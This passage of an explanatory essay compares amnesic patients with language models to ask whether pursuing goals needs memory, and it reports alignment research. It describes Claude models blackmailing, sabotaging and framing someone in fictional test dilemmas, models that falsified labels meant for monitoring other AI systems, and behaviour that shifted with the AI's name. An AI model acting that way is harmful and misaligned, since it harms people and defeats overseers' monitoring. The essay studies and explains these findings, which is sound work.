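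The models playing Hangman needed only short private notes, typically under 100 tokens. The best notes worked about as well as the full record of the model's reasoning, which was roughly ten times as long. Reading quickly doesn't help a model if its notes leave out the secret word, and a model that trusts its notes too readily can absorb outdated ones as fast as good ones.

Reading more also affects only how well an agent pursues a goal, not whether it has one, just as someone who has read many books on sailing may still not want to sail.

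### Whether trained character is stable

K.C. was polite to visitors for three decades, and that consistency partly made up for his memory loss. A model's weights are just as steady, but the same weights can produce very different behavior in different contexts.

Kutasov and colleagues tried to stop Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas like the one with Kyle. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted very similar temptations, but the rate fell only to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

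A different set of examples, in which a user faced the ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice, worked just as well with far less text. The model trained on them also did better in a broader audit of its behavior. Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, had learned how to behave in a particular kind of scenario. It had trained on dilemmas like those in the test and almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

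Training on stories could also help. The researchers trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave) and on fiction about AI systems that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. In separate runs, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through a later stage of training.

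Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, so its good behavior seems to have depended partly on the name. K.C. would presumably have stayed polite even if a visitor had called him by a different name.

The models, even Claude Opus 4.5, also gave different answers when researchers asked what Claude thinks and when they asked "what do you think". D.B., by contrast, described himself much as his daughter described him. Researchers could test models similarly by having a model rate its own traits in separate sessions, under different names, and comparing the ratings with its behavior.

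Better training has not solved the problem. In July 2026 Anthropic published case studies in which models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified labels meant for monitoring other AI systems. In December, Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the good results from advice and stories, because only some training carries over to new situations, and developers can't yet reliably predict which training will.

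For goals, "stable character" carries over only partly from patients to models. An agent that works on one app for fifty sessions reads much the same instruction each time, so even a narrow disposition may keep it working toward the same goal. A more general aim, such as being honest with everyone, has to persist through changes of name, tools and setting, and the patients are a poor guide to whether a model's aim will do so.

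Lapses don't have to end a project. If an agent has a 97% chance of staying on task in each session, independently of the others, the chance that it stays on task in all of fifty sessions is only about 22%. But if each session starts from a good list of unfinished work, an idle session loses only a little time, and the next one can continue the work. A session that deletes the list could end the project.

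A model can also have goals even if its character is unstable. The models that blackmailed Kyle persistently pursued the goal in their instructions, but the part of their character that should have stopped them failed.

In fairness to the models, researchers have looked for their worst behavior much harder than anyone looked for K.C.'s. Researchers have given models evidence of an affair and told them that they were about to be wiped. K.C.'s visitors were relatives, old friends and psychologists with questionnaires, and none of them put him through a comparable test.

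### Damaged memory or no memory

Finally, someone who thinks that goals need memory could object that these patients had damaged memories but did not lack memory entirely. That is true, but models don't lack memory entirely either.

| | Patient with severe amnesia | Model without files | Model with files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge from before the injury, or from training | Much of it | Yes | Yes |
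| Holding on to what is in front of it now | Yes, until distracted | Yes, within the context | Yes, within the context |
| New habits and feelings | Usually | No | No |
| New lasting memories of facts and events | Few or none | No | No |
| Written records | If she keeps them | No | Yes |

Even Mr. B., the patient who came closest to having no memory, still had his language, manners and marriage, and his diagnosis is in doubt. The woman who washes her plates without remembering the last minute has to know what a clean plate looks like. Something with no memory of any kind would lack even a stored rule for what to do next, so it couldn't pursue a goal for five seconds. A language model has many such rules stored in its weights.

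So the patients show agency with damaged memory. This still refutes the claim that pursuing a goal takes normal memory for new facts and events, since Angie had so little of it. It is also fairly good evidence that a model with files can pursue goals, because such a model lacks roughly what she lacked and has roughly what she used, apart from her slowly growing habits. The evidence is much weaker for a model without files, which is closer to a patient with no notebook, no family to remind her and no ability to form new habits. Nobody has reported such a patient carrying a new project through from one week to the next.
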